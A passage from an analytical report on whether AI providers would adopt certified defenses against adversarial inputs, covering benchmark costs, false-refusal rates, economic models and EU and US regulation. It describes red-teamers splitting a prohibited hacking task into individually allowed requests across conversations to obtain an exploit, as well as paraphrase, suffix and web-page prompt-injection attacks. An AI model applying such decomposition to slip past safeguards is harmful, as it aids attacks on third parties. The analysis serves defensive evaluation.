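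Users who trigger the safeguards usually get an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, but the loss of accuracy can still be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards sent to an older model. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

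Comparing Fable with Mythos isolates this loss, because the two differ only in their safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. He attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to hacking. Sellers of provable defenses should publish the same kind of comparison, testing one model on the same tasks with the defense on and off.

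In the system card's test of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused 0% through the programming interface and 0.34% in Anthropic's consumer chat product. Anthropic ran this test without the production classifiers, so the figures leave out the main source of false alarms. They do show the effect of a much simpler safeguard, the standing instructions that the chat product gives the model. Those instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, with almost no extra computation.

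Erase-and-check, a certified detector, wrongly flagged 3% of simple harmless prompts when run with Llama 2. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's willingness to interrupt up to 5% of sessions, because a session often contains many prompts. If the errors were independent, a session of ten prompts would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Published overheads for classifiers, though, leave out the staff who vet customers and investigate suspicious use, so the full cost of a provider's safeguards is higher than 1% of computation.

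### The dispute over what a certificate is worth

The main argument for paying more for a guarantee is that nearly all deterministic empirical defenses (those without randomness) fell to almost zero robustness when Chen and colleagues tested them against attackers with full access. Real attackers rarely have full access to a provider's classifiers, and Chen and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make such defenses useless. But it does mean that part of the protection depends on what attackers don't know.

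Cullen and colleagues nevertheless argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They first object that a system can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. Suppose an attacker changes a picture by a distance of 3, which moves it well inside the wrong class, and the system then certifies its decision within a radius of 1. The certificate is valid, but the original picture lies outside that radius. Someone who sees only that the decision was certified may therefore trust a result that the attacker chose.

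This objection is correct, but it applies only when the attacker exceeds the radius, as Cullen and colleagues accept. They argue that a deployer rarely knows how much an attacker changed the input, so a certificate can't be used to test for tampering.

They also object that certificates cover narrow kinds of alteration. Attackers can use other kinds, such as rotating a picture slightly. The rotated picture looks much the same to a person, but many of its pixel values change, so its distance from the original can be far larger than any certified radius. Certificates may even help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

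Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead deployers to neglect other protections. They base this partly on a comparison with privacy technology, where companies can use mathematical guarantees as advertising. The concern is plausible, but they give no example of a deployer that dropped a safeguard because of a certificate. A contract can reduce the risk by stating the radius and kind of alteration the certificate covers, and by requiring the deployer to keep its other safeguards.

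Even a partial guarantee could serve as one layer of protection among several, permanently covering a small range of alterations while developers update the other layers to handle everything else. A valid certificate from 2019 still holds in 2026, whatever attacks researchers have invented since, whereas Anthropic had to redesign its first classifiers within about a year because testers found new ways around them. Cullen and colleagues agree that any improvement helps but expect the harm from false confidence to outweigh the benefit.

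The value of a certified layer depends on which attacks get past the existing safeguards. The attacks that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports against the earlier classifiers disguised harmful content or spread it across a longer text. These changes are far too large for a certificate that covers a few tokens. On this evidence, a certified layer would mostly duplicate protection that providers already have.

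### Testing both approaches on four attacks

A certificate with a radius measured in tokens covers only the first of the four attacks below, and only if the attacker adds no more tokens than that radius allows.

Erase-and-check covers attacks that add a fixed string to a request, if the string fits within the chosen length. A certificate for replaced tokens is a poor substitute. In the test that Chen and colleagues designed to imitate added strings, a detector using random replacement was certified against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens, while the strings in their attacks were 20 tokens long. A provider's classifiers offer no proof, but the string has to get past both them and the model they protect.

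A full paraphrase changes far more of a request than a certificate for two replaced tokens covers. "How do I reset my router password?" and "My internet box has locked me out, what are the steps for getting back in?" are nearly the same request, but the only word they share is "my". A classifier that has learned to recognize meaning can catch a harmful request that has been paraphrased. If it misses the request, a classifier that also reads the answer may still catch the dangerous instructions, which are much the same however the user asks for them.

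Certificates compare an altered input with an original, but someone who pursues a harmful goal over several messages may never send one that is harmful by itself. The defense then has no harmful original to recover. Wang and colleagues distinguish safeguards that examine a single message from those that consider the whole conversation, and only the second kind can detect a harmful goal spread across several messages.

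Existing safeguards can fail. One team of outside testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal, but in ten sessions, according to Anthropic, the testers divided a prohibited hacking task into requests that were each allowed. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, always with help from a second, weaker model. In one session the testers also spread their requests over several new conversations, so a check limited to one conversation couldn't have connected them. Monitoring across an account has a better chance of connecting such requests, unless the attacker uses several accounts.

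An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may control the whole page and can write as much as they like, so a guarantee that covers only a few altered tokens doesn't help. Erase-and-check doesn't help either, because it looks for harmful requests and the user's request is harmless. A certificate that counts passages, such as RobustRAG's, works much better because it can cover one malicious page among ten, whatever that page contains. But it doesn't protect an agent that opens only one page, because there are no other pages to outweigh the malicious one. For such agents, providers rely on training and testing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for these attacks, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

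### Where the guarantee fits the threat

The table compares the two generations of Anthropic's weapons classifiers with three certified designs. The tests used different models and attacks, so the protection figures can't be ranked against one another.

| Safeguard | Measured protection | Cost to honest users | Extra computation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% | Any wording on the chosen subjects, without proof |
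| Two-stage classifiers with a probe (2026) | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic refused | About 1% | Any wording on the chosen subjects, without proof |
| Erase-and-check, 20-token suffix | 92% of test requests certified | 3% false refusals on simple prompts, up to 46.8% in a later test | 21 detector runs per request | Added strings of up to 20 tokens |
| Certified detector with random replacement | Average radius of 2.02 tokens | Not measured on independent traffic | Tens of thousands of detector runs per request | About two replaced tokens |
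| RobustRAG | 69% to 71% certified accuracy on news questions | Little change in most question answering, usually up to 10% in biography writing | One model run per passage | Any text in one of ten passages |

The classifiers are the better purchase for a public chatbot. They cost less, refuse fewer legitimate requests and can catch paraphrased attacks, which take no technical skill to write. A token-count certificate would make sense there only if added strings made up a large share of the attacks that got past the existing safeguards.

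A guarantee is more useful when something other than the defense limits what an attacker can change. For example, if a system answers questions from many independent news sites, an attacker may be able to plant text on one or two of them but not on most. The deployer can then choose a radius that matches the number of sites an attacker could realistically control. The sites have to be independent, because ten sites that republish the same article could all carry the same malicious text.

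A certificate can also suit image screening if an altered picture has to look unchanged to a human reviewer. The certificate covers faint changes spread over the picture, and the reviewer will probably notice obvious ones. Slight rotation or cropping would need a separate defense because the reviewer can miss it and the certificate may not cover it.

The guarantee requires the fewest checks when the deployer knows which part of the input an attacker can write. Suppose an online marketplace takes product data from a manufacturer's catalog and lets sellers add a note. It can run its detector for banned goods twice, once on the catalog data alone and once on the full listing, and block the listing if either check flags it. Then no note, however long, can get a product listed if the detector flags its catalog data. Erase-and-check needs more checks only because the deployer doesn't know where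 the attacker's text begins.

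## Judging whether providers would adopt without compulsion

A provider that is free to choose will install a provable defense only if it expects to gain more than it spends. Let H be the harm that the defense would prevent in a year, s the share of that harm that the provider would otherwise bear itself, and S the extra profit from customers who choose the product because of the defense. The costs are C for computation, U for profit lost when users leave, and E for engineering. The provider gains from adopting if

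s × H + S > C + U + E

H includes only attacks that fall within the radius and would get past the provider's existing safeguards.

The condition for society as a whole is different. All of H counts, whoever suffers it. Profit that moves from one company to another cancels out, so S and U disappear. The time that users waste on false refusals counts in full, although the provider notices it only when someone leaves. If W is the cost of that time, society gains if

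H > C + E + W

### A chatbot and a bank

The computing costs in these two examples follow from the prices and running times given earlier. All the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

A hypothetical consumer chatbot has 20 million users, who each send 50 requests a month and bring in $10 of profit a year. The provider is considering erase-and-check against added strings of up to 20 tokens, which costs $630 per million requests. The defense would prevent $30 million of harm a year, mostly to strangers. Without it, investigations and bad publicity would cost the provider 10% of that amount. Each false refusal wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time. A false-refusal rate of 3% drives away 2% of users, and a rate of 0.05% drives away 0.1%.

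A bank uses its own image classifier to spot forgeries among 10 million photographed documents a year, so it is both provider and deployer. Forgers make faint changes to the photographs to get them past the classifier. The bank is considering randomized smoothing with a vote over 100 copies, which takes 0.15 seconds per photograph on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour. The defense would prevent $2 million of fraud, and the bank would otherwise bear 90% of that loss. It would also send an extra 1% of documents to human checkers, at $3 each, and each delay would cost the customer $1.

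| Millions of dollars a year | Chatbot, 3% false refusals | Chatbot, 0.05% false refusals | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Part of it that the company would have borne | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Computation | 7.6 | 7.6 | under 0.001 |
| Engineering | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lost users (chatbot) or extra checks (bank) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Company's net gain** | **−10.6** | **−6.8** | **+1.0** |
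| Users' or customers' wasted time | 36 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Society's net gain** | **−15.6** | **+19.8** | **+1.1** |

The bank should adopt the defense, and it has a financial reason to do so without a law. It could certify every decision, at 110 seconds per photograph, and still gain $0.4 million. But the bank would lose money if the loss of accuracy sent more than about 4.3% of documents to human checkers. The best smoothing system of 2022 lost 5.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so the bank would have to measure the loss on its own documents before adopting the defense.

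If the chatbot with few false refusals adopted the defense, society would gain almost $20 million, but the provider would lose $6.8 million because it bears only a tenth of the harm. The provider would adopt the defense if it bore about a third of the harm, or if the certificate attracted 680,000 extra users. With 3% false refusals, the defense is a bad idea for both the provider and society, because the time users waste is worth more than the harm prevented. A regulator that considered only the harm to strangers would overlook that wasted time.

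The $30 million figure is the least certain. Most of the attacks reported against Anthropic's earlier classifiers were too large for any token-count certificate to cover. If the defense prevented less than about $10 million of harm, society would be worse off even at the lower refusal rate.

### When the losses fall on other people

Anderson (2001) described the economics behind the chatbot example in *Why Information Security is Hard*, arguing that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. His best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less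 fraud.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop others from using it to attack Amazon. By the same reasoning, customers have more reason to pay for defenses against prompt injection, which mostly harms them, than against jailbreaks that help someone hurt a stranger.

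### Buyers who cannot see quality

Customers who would benefit from a defense may still refuse to pay for it if they can't tell whether it works. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with used cars. Sellers know more about their cars than buyers, who can't tell good ones from bad. Both kinds therefore sell at the same price, and owners of good cars withdraw them.

Working defenses could disappear from the market if deployers can't tell them from imitations. Suppose a working defense is worth $30,000 a year to a deployer and costs $20,000 to supply, while a worthless imitation costs $1,000. If half the products on the market work and nobody can tell which, a deployer will pay at most $15,000. At that price, sellers of working defenses lose money and leave. Once deployers realize that only imitations remain, they stop buying, even though trade in working defenses would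 have benefited both sides.

Akerlof also showed that a market with many grades of quality can disappear entirely. In his model, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times that to the buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality below 1. These average 0.5 in quality, so they are worth 0.75 to buyers, less than the price. The same thing happens at any other price, so nobody buys.

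Security is especially prone to this problem because even specialists misjudge it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes two empirical defenses that a leading security conference accepted in consecutive years despite clearly flawed evaluations. Correcting one to three lines of code exposed the flaws. If expert reviewers can mistake a defense with zero robustness for one with robustness above 90%, a purchasing department is unlikely to notice the difference.

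### Whether a certificate can signal quality

A certificate should help, because a buyer's expert can check a proof without imagining every possible attack. But most buyers would see only the radius, which is easy to misread. If one seller advertises a radius of 20 tokens and another a radius of two, the first might cover strings added to the end of a prompt and the second replaced words, so neither product would substitute for the other. For images, the same alteration can have a straight-line distance of 1 and a summed distance of 31.

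If providers competed on radius, worse products could win, because a useless classifier can have a large average radius and a provider can increase a detector's radius by making it flag harmless prompts more often.

A common label could prevent this by stating the kind of alteration, the certified accuracy at a few fixed radii, and the false-refusal rate on a shared set of real traffic. Someone would have to verify the label, and Anderson explains how that can go wrong. Under the Orange Book, an early US standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller paid a commercial laboratory, so it could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones (reproduced in TaoSecurity's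 *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). Buyers of certificates should therefore choose and pay the evaluator, perhaps by sharing the expense.

Akerlof lists guarantees among the remedies for uncertain quality, but he means warranties, which make the seller pay when a product fails. A mathematical guarantee leaves the loss with the buyer. A seller could combine the two by promising to pay whenever an alteration within the radius changes a certified decision. This promise would cost the seller very little if the certificate is sound and a great deal if it is faulty, so buyers could treat it as some evidence of soundness. They could test the certificate by hiring people to alter known inputs. After a real attack, a claim would be harder to prove, since the buyer may never have seen the original input.

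### Competing on capability

Customers can see a model's speed, price and test scores, so providers compete on those. AI researchers call the performance, money or time that a developer gives up for safety an alignment tax, or safety tax. One recent measurement of this tax is the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that companies may profit from safety if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition can distort how they weigh the costs and benefits.

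Anderson adds a reason specific to software. In markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first company to attract a large following may keep it for years, so it is rational to ship early and fix security later. Such companies also need outside developers to build on their product, and mandatory security makes that harder. Provable defenses can make it harder to build on a language model too. A developer who wants to show answers as the model writes them will avoid a service that holds back each answer for a vote.

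### Evidence that companies pay voluntarily

Some providers pay for safety that their customers never asked for. Anthropic introduced its first weapons classifiers under its own safety framework, a published commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable, and accepted 23.7% more computation. Erase-and-check would add about 32% to the chatbot's computing bill in the example above. Those increases are fairly close, but providers would still have reason to choose classifiers over certificates, because classifiers cover far more of the attacks providers worry about and have since become much cheaper to run.

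Companies also react to alarm. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of several AI companies called for slower development after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. OpenAI said that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Postponing a share sale could cost a company far more than running a detector, although it may have several reasons to postpone. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in the article, says that the public tolerates serious AI failures but not airline crashes. If Reese is right, an incident would damage a provider's reputation less than it would an airline's.

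Businesses that expect attacks seem to use more defenses. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defenses in an organization depended on whether it had experienced threats or expected to become a target. This finding fits the bank better than the chatbot, since a bank knows that forgers exist and loses money when they succeed. But a survey can't show whether the threats or the defenses came first, and organizations with more defenses may also notice more attacks.

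### Evidence from surveys and products

Most surveys suggest that few customers are asking for protection against altered inputs, let alone for certificates. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. Among the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. They worried more about conventional security, such as who has access to a system. These figures probably overstate awareness, because nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire, saying they knew too little or the subject wasn't relevant to them.

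Indifference can be reasonable. Practitioners in that survey often dismissed an attack because it was infeasible given how they used their model. A factory that photographs its own parts with its own cameras, for example, has little need for a certificate.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that people with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference, so the finding is tentative. It is consistent with an earlier study they cite, in which Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners put functionality ahead of security. If the engineers who choose a model are not the people who worry about attacks, they may never consider certificates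 when comparing models.

UK surveys cover a broader range of businesses. For its *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, the government's technology department, DSIT, commissioned 350 interviews in early 2024 with businesses that used AI or were considering it. Nearly half had no security practices specifically for AI, according to IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025). In a later national survey, about 25% of the businesses and charities that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its risks, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*. The two surveys drew on different groups, so they don't show a decline. Both count any security practice, so the share of businesses that would look for a certified radius must be far smaller.

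In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), practitioners reviewed a set of checks meant to make deployed models more robust and generally welcomed the idea. However, one worried about the effort of setting up the checks for every model, and another wanted to know how much delay they would add.

No major provider appears to advertise a certified defense for a language model. A company might keep such a defense secret to avoid helping attackers, and practitioners in the same study recommended not telling users when the system detects an attack. But a provider that hopes to win customers with a certificate has to tell them about it. The most likely explanation is that providers don't expect the extra sales to cover the expense.

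### Adopting together

A provider that fears losing users to less restrictive rivals might adopt a defense if all of them did, but an agreement to do so is decisive only when lost customers are the main obstacle. In the chatbot example, joint adoption would remove at most the loss from departing users, which is $4 million at the higher refusal rate and $0.2 million at the lower one. At either rate, the provider would still lose $6.6 million a year on computation and engineering, because the agreement wouldn't make any provider pay for the harm to strangers.

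An agreement among providers also carries legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mainly on September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown and the leaders of the other companies publicly supported him. They argue that such an agreement makes paid subscriptions less valuable.

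The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not defenses. But its reasoning could also apply to an agreement that made every chatbot slower or more likely to refuse requests, since subscribers would again get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so they presumably would not object to one installing a defense on its own.

Companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request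 "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows safety benefits to outweigh a loss of competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

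For provable defenses, a shared measuring standard looks much safer under antitrust law than an agreement to adopt them. If rivals agree on how to state a radius and measure false refusals, each can still decide whether to install a defense, which one, and at what price. One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standards organization could address safety within existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Unlike an agreement to adopt, a standard would also help buyers compare products.

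Free-market groups want the agencies to go further. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked for clear safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from legal uncertainty goes unseen because it consists of projects that companies never start. It cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but rivals also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

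### Who pays in the end

If a provider does install a defense, it will try to pass the expense on to users. The table shows the effect on a chatbot user who sends 50 requests a month, using the prices assumed earlier for the monthly bill.

| Defense | Extra computation per user per month |
|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix of up to 20 tokens | $0.03 |
| Masked detector, two altered tokens | $0.45 |
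| Vote over ten full answers | $0.90 |
| Masked detector, three altered tokens | $4.49 |
| Vote over ten answers from a reasoning model | $12.15 |

A provider could absorb the first of these costs without anyone noticing, but the last would use up more than half of a $20 subscription. A provider that adopts alone can't raise its price far before customers move to a rival, so its shareholders would pay much of the cost. If every provider faced the same cost, prices would rise more and customers would pay a larger share. Deployers that rent a model by the token would see the increase on their bills and try to pass it on to their own customers.

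Lowering usage limits is a less visible way to raise prices. If a vote makes each request ten times as expensive, the provider can keep its price and its computing bill unchanged by cutting the allowance from 50 requests a month to five. Free users can't be charged more, so they would probably face the limits first.

False refusals mostly waste the time of the minority of users who often ask about sensitive topics. Because these users are few, the provider loses little when they leave and has little reason to reduce the refusals.

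A provider can also restrict the defense to customers who will pay for it. Anderson describes how technology companies charge different customers different prices for nearly the same product, often by disabling features in the cheap version. He quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from buying the cheaper ticket. Selling a certified version to large businesses at a higher price would fit this pattern.

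Whether such a restriction makes sense depends on who the attacker is. A recruitment firm that pays for protection against instructions hidden in CVs gets the full benefit, whatever other customers buy. A defense sold only to businesses would achieve almost nothing against jailbreaks, because an attacker would open an ordinary account. To defend against jailbreaks, the provider has to protect the public version and exempt customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. Ordinary users then face the false refusals, and vetted customers give up some time and privacy to avoid them.

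## Finding out what regulation requires

A law could make providers pay for a provable defense that the market doesn't reward. Whether an existing law does so depends on the kind of evidence it requires. That evidence could be a proof, such as a certificate; a test result, such as the share of known attacks that a system stops; or only a documented process, in which the company writes down how it assesses and reduces a risk and then follows its own plan. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require documented processes and some test results, but none of them requires a proof.

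### High-risk systems in the EU

The most detailed technical rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, explicitly covers adversarial examples and requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

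The paragraph doesn't specify a radius or a method. A provable defense could count as prevention, but so could an uncertified filter, and a certificate doesn't help detect or respond to an attack. The measures also only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider could argue that smoothing is inappropriate because it makes the system less accurate for honest users.

The Act also uses "robustness" differently from AI researchers. In Article 15 it mostly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A certificate is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) discusses this and other legal difficulties with the provisions.

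According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If smoothing lowers a recruitment system's accuracy from 90% to 82%, the provider has to declare the 82% but not the 90%, so an employer can't tell how much accuracy the defense took away. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

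The job-application system from the prompt-injection example would normally be high-risk, because the Act lists the screening of applicants. The bank's forgery detector probably would not be, because the list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU delayed it by amending the Act through a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the delay gives the EU time to put the necessary standards in place.

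Those standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them, including ones on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. If a standard listed certified accuracy as an accepted measure, more providers would calculate it.

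For now, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, covers whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. Those test records could include a certificate or the results of ordinary attacks.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Every provider must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and tampering. Adversarial testing means attacking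 the model and observing the results, so it produces empirical evidence.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, safeguards should be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. The chapter's examples include filters on inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, gradual release, and techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees with high assurance. A provable defense is an example of the last, but a company that signs the code may choose other safeguards from the list. A certificate for two replaced tokens wouldn't show that a model withstands jailbreaks in general.

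The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a date the amendments left unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

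For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than erase-and-check would cost the hypothetical chatbot provider. But the Commission would have to show that the company broke a duty, and not having a certificate isn't a breach in itself. A provider would have a good defense if its uncertified classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any certified detector.

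### California and New York

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company identifies catastrophic risks, applies safeguards against them, reviews whether the safeguards are adequate and uses third parties to assess them. The company chooses which safeguards to use. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

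GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own practices, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies report.

The law can still make a voluntary defense binding. If a company's framework promises a certified detector, the company has to run it. To drop the detector, the company must change the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that never made the promise has none of these duties, so its lawyers may advise against mentioning certificates.

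The law also prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could matter for a faulty certificate, such as the eight-token radius of Certified Semantic Smoothing. A company that relied on the published theorem might be excused, but probably not if it kept advertising the radius after its engineers had found the error. The public might never see the radius, because companies may leave out details to protect their cybersecurity.

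New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires much the same frameworks and reports as California's law. Both laws concern risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage, so neither covers a hidden instruction in a CV.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the chatbot example, the provider would lose at least $6.8 million a year by running erase-and-check. A single fine would therefore not persuade the provider to run the defense, even if it had promised to do so in its framework.

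These state rules may become stricter. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue regulations under the RAISE Act. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The same month, he ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards. Those standards could set a required level of robustness, which the current law does not.

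### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer would have to meet |
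|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three to lead to a numerical requirement, because the government would write the standards and test models against them. Its sponsors also want safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. States could adopt stronger rules. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem. The effect of the MONITOR Act would depend largely on what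 evidence the regulator wanted before approving a model.

Any of these systems would need people who can check the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing before release binds companies only as far as the testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the staff and tools to keep up. The same limit applies to certificates, since an agency that accepted Certified Semantic Smoothing's theorem without checking the proof would have approved a radius that should have been zero.

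Outside auditors may require provable defenses before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If a developer had a certificate, an auditor could recalculate it.

### Technical standards

Unlike the laws, technical standards discuss proofs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove that a network's output remains stable over a defined range of inputs. Such a proof is a certificate in the sense used here. The standard leaves the size of the range to the user, so a company can follow it and still prove stability only over a trivially small range.

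NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is non-binding guidance. It lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the main defenses against altered inputs, and warns that all of them involve trade-offs.

Aviation regulators have the most experience accepting proofs as evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, but it was written for conventional software. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust, and treats formal methods as one way to do so. The agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already studied these methods on a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. Such a network is small and reads a limited set of sensor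 values with known ranges, which makes it far easier to verify than a chatbot.

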